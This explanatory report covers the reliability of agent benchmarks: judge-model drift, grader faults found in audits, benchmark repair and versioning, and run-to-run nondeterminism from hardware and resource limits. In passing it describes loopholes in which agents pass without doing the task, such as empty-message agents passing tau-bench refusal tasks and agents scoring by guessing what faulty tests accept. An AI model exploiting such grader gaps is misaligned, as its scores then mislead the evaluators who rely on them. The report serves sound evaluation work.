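Claude came first every time. It led by one dialogue with Claude in both roles, two with Gemini and one with GPT-5.4, so there is no sign that its first place depended on having a judge from its own family. GPT-5.4 may have benefited somewhat from its own family, because when GPT-5.4 filled both roles, its score as an agent fell by 5 dialogues, compared with 7 for Claude and 12 for Gemini. But most of that difference comes from Gemini's unusually large drop, and when Gemini filled both roles, its own score fell slightly more than the others' did.

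The gaps were one or two dialogues, so the test can rule out only a strong preference. It also can't separate the judge's effect from the simulated user's, because GPT-5.4 took both roles and may have judged more strictly or revealed less as the user. Regrading the original dialogues with each judge would isolate the judge's effect. Ye and colleagues changed both roles because the original transcripts would still contain any help the Claude user had given.

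### When the judge changes

A model grader's labels can drift overnight. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge regraded 150 answers a day after first grading them and changed many of its labels, although the researchers had altered nothing. The likely cause was the command-line program they used to reach the model, which had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens before their prompt. The researchers locked the program to one version, turned off automatic updates and regraded the affected comparisons in a single batch.

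Fixing, or "pinning", the exact version of the model and its software prevents such changes only while that version remains available. During *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers noticed within hours because they kept regrading a few fixed test items at temperature 0. They also compared five pairs of old and new versions, and strictness changed in all five, but not in a consistent direction. Evaluators can keep their own copy of a model if its weights are downloadable. Whichever model they use, they also need to record the exact version, which Dong and colleagues' saved files don't show because they name only the Claude Sonnet family.

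Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't always make an old judge's scores comparable with a new one's. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a minor update, from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, after which the judge gave 93% of research proposals the same score. Shifting every score by a constant would leave those proposals tied. Of the proposals that the old version had placed in the top 30%, 59% dropped out of that group after the update.

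Two judges can rank agents the same way but differ in strictness. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a Qwen judge and a Gemini judge scored the same 2,070 agent transcripts. On one measure, their rankings of the agents were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.999), but their score levels differed. A pass mark chosen with one judge may therefore be too strict or too lenient with another. After changing judges, an evaluator should regrade all the stored trials that will be compared.

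### Several votes

Grading a trial several times and taking the majority verdict makes a judge more consistent. Patel and colleagues similarly ran their judge five times on each transcript and averaged the scores. But neither method removes a bias that all the gradings share.

Suppose a judge grades 100 refund messages. On 90 of them, each grading has a 90% chance of being right. The other 10 are long, friendly messages that leave out something important, and the judge's bias towards length means that each grading has only a 20% chance of being right. If the gradings of a message are otherwise independent, majority voting has this effect:

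| Votes per message | Chance that a repeat gives the same verdict | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 83.0% |
| 3 | 93.2% | 88.5% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 89.8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90.0% |

Five votes remove most of the inconsistency, but accuracy can't rise above 90%, because voting makes the judge more consistently wrong on the ten long messages. The chance of a correct verdict on each of these falls from 20% with one vote to about 6% with five. Averaging scores doesn't remove consistent errors either. If a judge scores 5 points too high on average, with a random error of 10 points (one standard deviation), averaging 25 gradings reduces the random error to 2 points but leaves the 5-point bias unchanged.

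Using different models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an example of twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores cuts random error to 0.29 of a single judge's but leaves bias almost unchanged, reducing it only as much as averaging 1.1 judges with independent biases would.

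Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member alone on 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 items.

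Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so model judges may do better on agent tasks with clearer criteria. But even when the panel's verdict was unanimous, it was wrong on 9% of items. Evaluators who have people check only the items that divide the judges would miss these errors, so people should also check a sample of the unanimous verdicts.

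## How often are grading rules wrong, and what happens to old scores when they are repaired?

Researchers who audit agent benchmarks often find faults even where code does all the grading. In most of the audits below, between about 5% and 39% of the tasks had a confirmed fault. The share was 59% in an audit limited to problems that a strong model did not solve consistently. A faulty grader still gives the right verdict on any result that the fault doesn't affect. A wrong verdict is either a false fail (the grader rejects a right result) or a false pass (it accepts a wrong result).

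*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a trustworthy benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an agent if and only if the agent has solved the task. The paper's Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns these into specific checks, such as whether agents can see the correct answers and whether a text comparison allows for different wording.

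τ-bench's airline tasks break the first condition. Some customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. An agent that sends only empty messages also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes without knowing the policy. This agent scores 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o. The refund task with a 45-day-old kettle would have the same weakness if its grader checked only the database. Requiring the agent to look up the order and explain the refusal would fix it.

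SWE-bench Verified does not meet the second condition, because its unit tests can miss cases that a faulty repair gets wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that such errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for graphics processors, overstated their success by 31 percentage points because its tests tried too few kinds of input. Using the checklist on CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, removed an overestimate of 33 points.

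### Correct results marked as failures

Dong and colleagues found wrong verdicts in 23 of 150 failed computer-use trials (15.3%). In 16 of the 23, the agent had succeeded but the grader rejected the result. In the other seven, the task was impossible to complete as supplied.

| Benchmark | Failed trials reviewed | Grader rejected a right result | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
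| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

In WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was still marked as failing. AssistantBench uses the live web, where agents encountered unresponsive search engines and tests designed to block automated visitors. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

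The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate runs from 10.4% to 22.0%. This range accounts only for chance in choosing the trials, but the reviewers also disagreed with each other. Two groups of people checked 104 trials, including all those on which the study's two judge models had disagreed. The four reviewers' estimates of the error rate for these trials ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. The results for single benchmarks are even less certain. For example, the study found no errors in 24 WorkArena failures, but the true rate could still be up to about 14%.

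The 15.3% is a share of failures, so its effect on a score depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose graders wrongly rejected 10.7% of an agent's recorded failures, as in this sample, and made no other mistakes. Correcting those errors would raise a recorded score of 20% to about 28.6%, and a score of 80% to about 82.1%. In practice, the share of wrongly recorded failures is probably higher for strong agents, because they more often produce correct results that the grader rejects.

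### What an audit of failures misses

Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so we can't use their audit to estimate how many passes were wrong. Correcting only one kind of error can make a score less accurate. In this invented example, an agent gets the right result in 50 of 100 trials.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right result | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong result | 10 | 40 |

The recorded score is 55%. An auditor who reads all 45 failures will find the five false fails and raise the score to 60%, although the true score is 50%.

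Evaluators have more reason to read the transcript of a surprising failure than that of a pass, which looks like good news. To find false passes, they can read a sample of passed trials or test the grader on results they know are wrong.

### Testing graders with planted errors

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, built a system that writes graders automatically. They needed reliable verdicts to compare it with, so they began by testing the official graders of several benchmarks. For 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, they took each reference solution and made variations on it. For the refund task, their method would produce something like this:

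| Attempt | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| Refund $40 for the kettle | Pass |
| Do nothing | Fail |
| Refund a slightly different amount | Fail |
| Refund $40 and also look up another order | Pass |

The graders gave the right verdict on every attempt in 89 of the 146 tasks. In another 33, they rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted at least one attempt with a missing step or a slightly wrong detail. On average, they caught only 53% of such flawed attempts in those tasks. In the remaining 24, the reference solution doesn't change the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database check. Such an agent earned full marks in 23 of these, so τ-bench's successor still had this weakness. The graders never rejected a harmless variation, but the variation was only an extra lookup, which is a mild test of strictness.

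Zhang and colleagues had a language model read the graders of 82 tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional work, and report possible faults. It produced 723 reports. A second model tried to refute each one and failed for 158. The team then tested 70 reports by running an example through the real grader, which confirmed 36 faults in 27 of the 82 tasks. Most of the other tests were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the team's environment. Counting the untested reports would raise the number of faulty tasks to 62, so 27 is probably too low and 62 may be too high.

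Of the 158 surviving reports, 91 described graders that were too lenient and 29 described graders that were too strict. One lenient grader compared overall totals without checking the individual records behind them. One strict grader gave zero to a standard way of writing commands for a computing cluster.

Planted errors need checking too, because some turn out to be harmless. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Zhang and colleagues made 133 shortened or altered versions of the reference solutions, and 44 passed the official tests. Manual review showed that 34 of these still met every requirement. The other ten were false passes, spread over 6 of the 33 tasks the team could test. On a related set of science tasks, the same method revealed false passes in 3 of 39 tasks.

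Graders often check that the requested change happened, but not whether anything else changed. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) altered correct solutions to 48 tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps. The graders rejected all 168 attempts with missing or wrong work. But in six tasks they passed an attempt that did everything right and then repeated an action, leaving an extra record. The refund task's third check guards against this kind of error by requiring exactly one accepted refund request.

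Abrich repaired the AppWorld graders by having them count the new records. The repaired versions rejected all six duplicates and accepted the six correct solutions. Abrich also regraded 17 older agent trials. The original graders had passed 13 of them, and all 13 passed under the repaired ones too, which is some evidence that the repair didn't make the graders too strict.

### Faults in the tools

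Even a careful comparison of databases can give the wrong verdict if a tool doesn't work as described. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examined 34 tools for changing data in four benchmarks. The researchers turned each tool's description into an executable contract, a list of conditions that a program can check. In three benchmarks, a program called the tools and compared the data before and after. In the fourth, the researchers read the code by hand. They confirmed seven tool defects and one faulty grading method.

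The fourth benchmark, MedAgentBench, simulates a patient record system. When an agent submits a change, the environment reports success but doesn't change the record. The benchmark's paper discloses this simplification, but the agent's instructions don't mention it. The grader accepts the success message as evidence of the change, so the success rate can show only whether the agent sent the right request. A careful agent that rereads the record would find its change missing and might send the request again.

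In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the tool that adds mobile data to a phone line should refuse if the line is suspended, but that check was disabled in the code. In 1,135 of 2,285 tasks, the grader reads data that this fault can affect, though none of the reference solutions uses the tool on a suspended line. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 trials that did. The grader passed all of them with the faulty tool and none with a working one. These results don't show how many verdicts on real agents the fault has changed.

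The shop's refund tool could have a similar fault and pay out after the 30-day limit. The fault wouldn't affect the ordinary refund task, where the order arrived eight days ago. With the 45-day-old kettle, a careless agent might request the refund anyway. A working tool would block the request and leave the database correct, but the faulty one would pay out and cause the agent to fail.

### Twenty-eight defects in one suite

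*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of 23 tasks in which agents revive software that no longer runs or rebuild software from a specification. While building and auditing the suite, the team recorded 28 defects in its own graders. Of these, 24 caused false fails and two caused false passes. In all but one case, the team had at first blamed the model.

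Agreement between models was one useful sign that a reference answer might be wrong. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference answer, which turned out to include a scaling factor missing from the instructions. Agreement isn't proof, since models can share a mistake. In another case, four models agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The benchmark had repaired a badly formed shape before calculating the reference area, but not before grading. The team also solved the tasks using the methods prescribed in the instructions and found four pass marks that those methods couldn't reach.

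One of the false passes came from a rule that gave full marks for passing 90% of the cases. With 13 chip designs, passing 12 was enough, even if the grader had proved the thirteenth wrong. The other came from a fluid-dynamics task, where the grader accepted a figure that the agent's program reported about itself instead of calculating it from the program's results. The strongest models had written real solvers, but the task didn't require one, so Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that the scores showed that models could write one.

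False fails outnumber false passes by 12 to 1 in this suite, whereas lenient graders are about three times as common as strict ones among the reports on *Agents' Last Exam*. Much of the difference probably comes from how each team looked for faults. Liu's team mostly investigated results that the grader had rejected, while Zhang's model searched the grading code for faults that would make it either too lenient or too strict. Neither ratio is a good estimate of how often each error occurs in ordinary use.

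### When the instructions and the grader disagree

Many false fails come from requirements the agent could not have known. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used language models to compare the instructions, reference solutions, grading code and environments of ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. They found 12 defects, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them. Nine subject experts had helped review the benchmark before its release. In one defective task, the agent was told to give drugs in SMILES, a chemical notation, but the grader searched for their ordinary names.

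The τ²-bench flight booking task is harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy, and the grader rejected its solution, though Anthropic considers that solution better for the user. If the task is meant to test whether the agent can help the customer within the written policy, the result was a false fail, and the grader should accept the solution. If it is meant to test whether the agent respects the airline's intentions, the designers should close the loophole. They could regrade old trials with a more lenient grader, but they would have to run new trials if they changed the policy.

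### Repairing Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks. People and language models reviewed them before release, and the team tested whether agents could cheat. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit that followed and the repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1.

For each task, one AI agent collected the files, records of earlier trials and users' reports. Another classified the fault and proposed a repair. A third challenged this diagnosis and ran the reference solution to see whether it still passed. The maintainers then decided what to change. Only 57% of the tasks that the agents flagged were repaired, and the agents missed 29% of the repaired tasks.

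The maintainers repaired 28 tasks. Some had more than one kind of fault, so the numbers below add up to more than 28.

| Cause | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and grader disagree | 16 | The grader required a database file to stay exactly the same, but the instructions didn't mention this |
| Task drift | 12 | A software package or web page changed after the benchmark's release |
| Environment problems | 8 | The reference solution ran out of memory |

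Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions. Some tasks changed dramatically, as these average pass rates show.

| Task | Parts repaired | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instructions, environment, tests and resource limits | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| sam-cell-seg | Instructions and tests | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| rstan-to-pystan | Reference solution | 58.3% | 58.3% |
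| overfull-hbox | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

Pass rates rose on 17 of the 28 tasks, fell on ten and stayed the same on one. Together, these changes add about 4.2 points to the average score on the full benchmark. Five tasks contribute 3.4 of those points, and on these the old tests had often rejected valid solutions. Some smaller changes may be due to chance, because the agents attempted the tasks again. But the pass rate on overfull-hbox fell because the old grader had given credit for wrong answers, after a faulty build left it without the correct one.

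The effect on individual agents varied much more than the average suggests. The largest gain was 12 points, while the two weakest agents' scores fell slightly. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks. The agents' order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979), but some moved by up to three places. The old version therefore showed fairly well which agents were broadly better, but it was a poor guide to how many tasks they could do or which of two agents with similar scores was ahead.

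### The end of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench. It had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks, discarded 68% of them and chose 500 from the rest. A later audit still found 26 tasks whose tests accepted incorrect code fixes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company no longer considered the benchmark a good measure of the best models, because models had seen some of the problems in training and because some of the grading was faulty. According to the website Useful Machines, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark,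 because faulty tasks are more common among problems that a strong model does not solve consistently.

These faults matter most when scores are high. If an agent can solve every sound task but fails 16% of tasks because of faulty tests, its score stops at 84%. After that, improvements in its ability don't raise the score, and any further gain comes from guessing what the faulty tests accept.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited the benchmark in a similar way.

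### Which old results survive a repair

The developers of Terminal-Bench now number its versions according to what should happen to old trials. In a version number of the form x.y.z, each part has a specific meaning:

- **x: re-run.** The agent's situation has changed, for example through new tasks, clearer instructions, different tools or more time.
- **y: regrade.** Only the grader has changed, for example to accept more correct answers or to close a gap.
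- **z: reuse.** Old results stand, because only the documentation or something else that doesn't affect trials or verdicts has changed.

This is why version 4.0 followed 3.0 even though the benchmark is mostly the same. The update changed time and memory limits, repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that the latest models always solved and two whose solutions were public.

By the same rule, 17 of the 28 repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 required new trials, because they changed the instructions, the environment or the resource limits. Six changed the tests but none of these, so regrading would have been enough if the evaluators had saved the necessary files. One of the six was the repair to polyglot-c-py, the task with the largest gain. The other five changed only the reference solution, which would normally leave old results unchanged, but one of them, the repair to overfull-hbox,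 made the grader reject answers it had accepted before. Maintainers should therefore choose the version number based on how a repair affects trials and verdicts, not on which file they edited.

For a suite containing the three example tasks, a series of changes might look like this, starting from version 1.0.0:

| Change | New version | What happens to old trials |
|---|---|---|
| The memory grader also accepts "the parcel locker by the trains" | 1.1.0 | Regrade the memory trials |
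| The documentation explains the scheduling puzzle more clearly, but the agent never sees it | 1.1.1 | Keep all results |
| The scheduling instructions include an example of the required JSON format | 2.0.0 | Re-run the scheduling task |
| The refund grader starts to check that the customer's address hasn't changed | 2.1.0 | Regrade the refund trials, if the final databases still exist |
| The refund tool refuses a second refund for the same item | 3.0.0 | Re-run the refund task |

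Even a small regrade can change a ranking. Suppose agent A passed a memory task in 6 of 10 trials and agent B passed in 7. If two of A's failed trials gave an answer that the repaired rule accepts, and none of B's did, A leads 8 to 7 although neither agent ran again. The evaluator must regrade every agent's trials, including the passes, because correcting only the trials that someone complained about would favour the agents with the most attentive developers.

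When several parts of an evaluation change at once, it is hard to tell why the score changed. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, whose grader rejected correctly rounded numbers. Anthropic reports that the score rose to 95% after fixes to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive agent harness. Those two scores don't show how much of the gain came from better grading. Regrading the original trials before changing the harness would have measured the effect of the grader fixes alone.

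### Freezing a flawed rule or repairing it

Freezing a benchmark keeps old and new results comparable without rerunning many agents, which is expensive and may be impossible for older models that are no longer available. If a faulty rule took the same number of points from every agent, the benchmark would still rank them correctly. The high rank correlation between Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 partly supports this argument.

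Grading errors affect some agents more than others. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness rose three places after the repair, while weaker agents gained nothing. A false fail only lowers the score of an agent that can do the task, so leaving the rule unrepaired tends to understate the lead of the strongest agents. False passes are even riskier to keep if developers use the scores to choose or train agents, because the scores then reward the wrong behaviour.

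Repairs can also make a benchmark unfair. Before version 2.1, the company Z.ai released a corrected Terminal-Bench 2.0 with changes that helped the tasks run under Claude Code. These changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Z.ai also added a warning to five tasks that the agent couldn't read images directly, which is false for agents that can. Buchanan and colleagues avoided changes for particular harnesses. Z.ai had also added the grader's expectations to the instructions, which can give away part of the solution. Buchanan and colleagues preferred to make the grader accept every correct solution.

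Converting old scores with a formula is cheaper than running agents again, but much less reliable. Across the 19 agents, the best-fitting line was

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

An agent that scored 60% on version 2.0 would therefore score about 64.5% on version 2.1. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than 7 points above the formula's prediction. The formula describes the average change well enough, but it isn't precise enough to rank two agents with similar scores.

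Repairing a clearly wrong rule is usually better than leaving it in place, as long as every published score is labeled with the version of the rules used. Maintainers can group repairs into one release to limit re-runs, and regrade old trials where the saved evidence allows. They should also keep the old version available so that a team halfway through comparing two agents can finish under the same rules.

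## Why does the same agent score differently on another machine?

Two teams can run the same agent on the same tasks, with the same reliable grader, and still get different scores. The model may write different text on different hardware. The containers may allow different amounts of memory or time, and the websites and services that the agent uses may have changed between the runs. Part of the gap is usually ordinary variation between runs, because scores also change when one team runs the same agent twice on one machine.

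### Rounding and the order of addition

Language models compute with rounded numbers, and rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Many models run in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Just above 1, the numbers that BF16 can represent are about 0.0078 apart, and the computer rounds each result to the nearest one. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

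- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078. The two small numbers make 0.0043, which is more than half of the gap, so the total rounds up.
- (1 + 0.0016) + 0.0027 = 1. Each small number is less than half of the gap, so it disappears when the computer rounds the result.

The exact answer is 1.0043. In FP32, a format with 32 bits, both orders give the same result.

A model does a vast number of these additions to calculate a probability for each possible next token. At temperature 0 it picks the most probable one, so a tiny rounding difference changes its choice only when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the two replies differed from that word on.

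The order of addition changes because a graphics processor (GPU) divides long sums among its cores, and the best division depends on how much other work there is. Servers process several requests together in a batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain the effect in *CoRun* with a row of four numbers. If the batch contains only this row, two cores share it and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four rows, there is enough work to give each core whole rows, so a single core computes ((a + b) + c) + d. A different type or number of GPUs can also change the calculation.

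Researchers have disagreed about why results vary even when the machine stays the same. Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to the order in which parallel parts of the calculation finish. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) rejects this explanation. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results, and a model's calculations don't normally depend on which core finishes first. According to the article, the variation comes mainly from other people's requests, which change the batch size.

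In an experiment that supports this, the company sent Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant calculations, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

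Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The table shows the standard deviation of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy across these combinations, in percentage points.

| Number format | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH500 (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 9.15 | 1.04 |
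| FP16 | 5.74 | 1.12 |
| FP32 | 0 | 0.12 |

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers can produce large differences in score. On MATH500, accuracy varied by only about one point between combinations, even though more than 90% of the BF16 replies differed, because differently worded solutions often reach the same answer.

### How one token changes a whole trial

An agent acts on what it writes, so a small difference in wording can lead to a different tool call, a different result and then a different plan. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced this in two trials of a SWE-bench Verified task. The agent, Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, had to change how Django, a web framework, goes through pages of results. Its first 93 tokens were the same in both trials, but it then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other.

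In the first trial, the agent searched a single file and inserted its code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two agent harnesses at two temperatures. They repeated the 500 tasks ten times for each of these 12 setups, for a total of 60,000 trials. In each setup, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. The table shows two of the agents.

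| Agent | Temperature | Average score | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% |

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points, so evaluators who choose temperature 0 for repeatability may be measuring a worse agent than the one people use.

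Lowering the temperature delayed the first difference between trials. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56. That is still within the first 1% of the transcript, and usually before the agent has called a tool. The environment can't have caused a difference that early, although it may add others later.

This spread makes it hard to attribute a small gap in scores to the machine. Suppose two teams each run the suite once with the same agent, and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues found. The difference between the two teams' scores then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Even if their machines are equivalent, the teams will see a gap of 3 points or more about 16% of the time.

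An agent can also get the same total score in two runs while passing different tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how well agents operate parts of computer interfaces, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

Newer models' scores still vary between runs, though often too little to change the ranking much. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark on making programs faster, ran eight agents three times. Their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the same agents came first, second and last every time, and the others swapped places only within small groups. In *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% on a set of OSWorld tasks, with a spread of 1.8 points over five runs.

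### The price of identical output

Some inference engines, the programs that run a model on a server, have a slower deterministic mode that is meant to give the same output for the same request. In a test by Thinking Machines, producing 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with batch-invariant calculations. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used engine, processes 24% to 36% less text per second. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with batch-invariant methods in general.

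Their own system, CoRun, avoids much of this slowdown by running the ordinary fast calculations on batches of a fixed size. It processes each prompt separately, then fills empty places in the batch with dummy entries while generating the reply. CoRun processed 15% to 324% more text per second than the batch-invariant methods.

Deterministic modes don't always work as intended. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define inference as deterministic if the same prompt, settings and initial random state always give the same probabilities, down to the last bit. They tested two setups each of SGLang and vLLM, another common engine, while varying four things:

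- the other requests in the batch
- whether the engine read the prompt all at once or in pieces
- whether the engine had generated a piece of text itself or received it as part of the prompt
- whether it reused stored calculations for the beginning of a prompt

The last two matter especially for agents, which resend a growing conversation to the model with every call. Three of the four setups passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every category with Gemma 3 4B. A mismatch in the probabilities doesn't always change the chosen token, so these results show that replies could differ, but not how often they do. Qin and colleagues' own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

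Even a perfect deterministic mode may not help a second team. CoRun's guarantee, for example, applies only while the hardware, software and number format stay the same. The same model can also give different outputs in different inference engines, even when their settings appear to match (*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, 2026).

FP32 gave much more consistent results across hardware in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, but it doubles the memory and time a model needs. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32 bits. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies differed between configurations.

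Identical output is most useful for debugging, because a developer can reproduce a failure exactly. It is less useful for estimating how good an agent is, because ten identical trials provide no more information than one, and a harmless change to the prompt could still lead the agent to take different steps.

### Memory limits

Containers can also differ in how much memory and processing power they allow. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster and its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most unrelated to the model's ability.

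The cause was how the cluster enforced the benchmark's recommended resources. Container software has separate settings for the guaranteed allocation, which is the amount reserved for a container, and the kill limit, which is the amount at which the system shuts the container down. Anthropic's cluster used the recommended figure for both. If that figure is 2 GB, an agent that briefly needs 2.1 GB while installing a package loses the whole trial. The official leaderboard used a provider that let containers exceed the figure temporarily.

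Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, keeping the model, agent harness and tasks the same. These are the results for three of them:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Up to three times the amount | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

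Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount prevented most of the crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Raising it further increased the success rate by almost 4 points but reduced errors by only 1.6. Even if every trial saved from a crash had succeeded, this would explain less than half of the gain. The extra memory also let agents use approaches that had not been possible before.

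On a task to fit a statistical model, for example, some models begin by installing many Python packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any code. Other models do the mathematics with Python's standard library and need much less memory. A tight limit therefore favours agents that use little memory, and a generous one helps agents that use heavy tools. Either can be reasonable to test, but scores from different limits aren't comparable.

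The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed resource allocation and a higher kill limit for each task, close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by chance. A kill limit of three times the recommended amount worked for Terminal-Bench 2.0, but other suites need their own tests. Until evaluators publish and match these settings, the company advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points.

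### Time limits

A time limit measured in seconds includes the time the agent spends waiting for the model. Suppose an agent needs 60 model calls to finish a task with a 30-minute limit. If each call takes 20 seconds, it finishes in 20 minutes. If the provider is busy and each call takes 40 seconds, the agent runs out of time after 45 calls, although it has made the same decisions.

In Buchanan and colleagues' tests of Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of the failed trials ran out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI, though these harnesses ran different models. The grader still checks whatever the agent has left behind when time runs out, and 11.8% of the timed-out trials passed.

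Buchanan and colleagues also gave some agents up to 32 times the usual time limit. With the standard limit, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. The longer limit closed this gap, and it reduced a 30-point gap for GPT 5.4 mini to 5 points. Most of Codex's apparent advantage therefore came from speed. That may matter to a buyer who needs results quickly, but it doesn't show that the agent can solve more tasks in Codex.

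Smaller models such as Gemma 4 31B solved more tasks as the time limit rose, but levelled off well below the stronger models, so most of their remaining failures had other causes.

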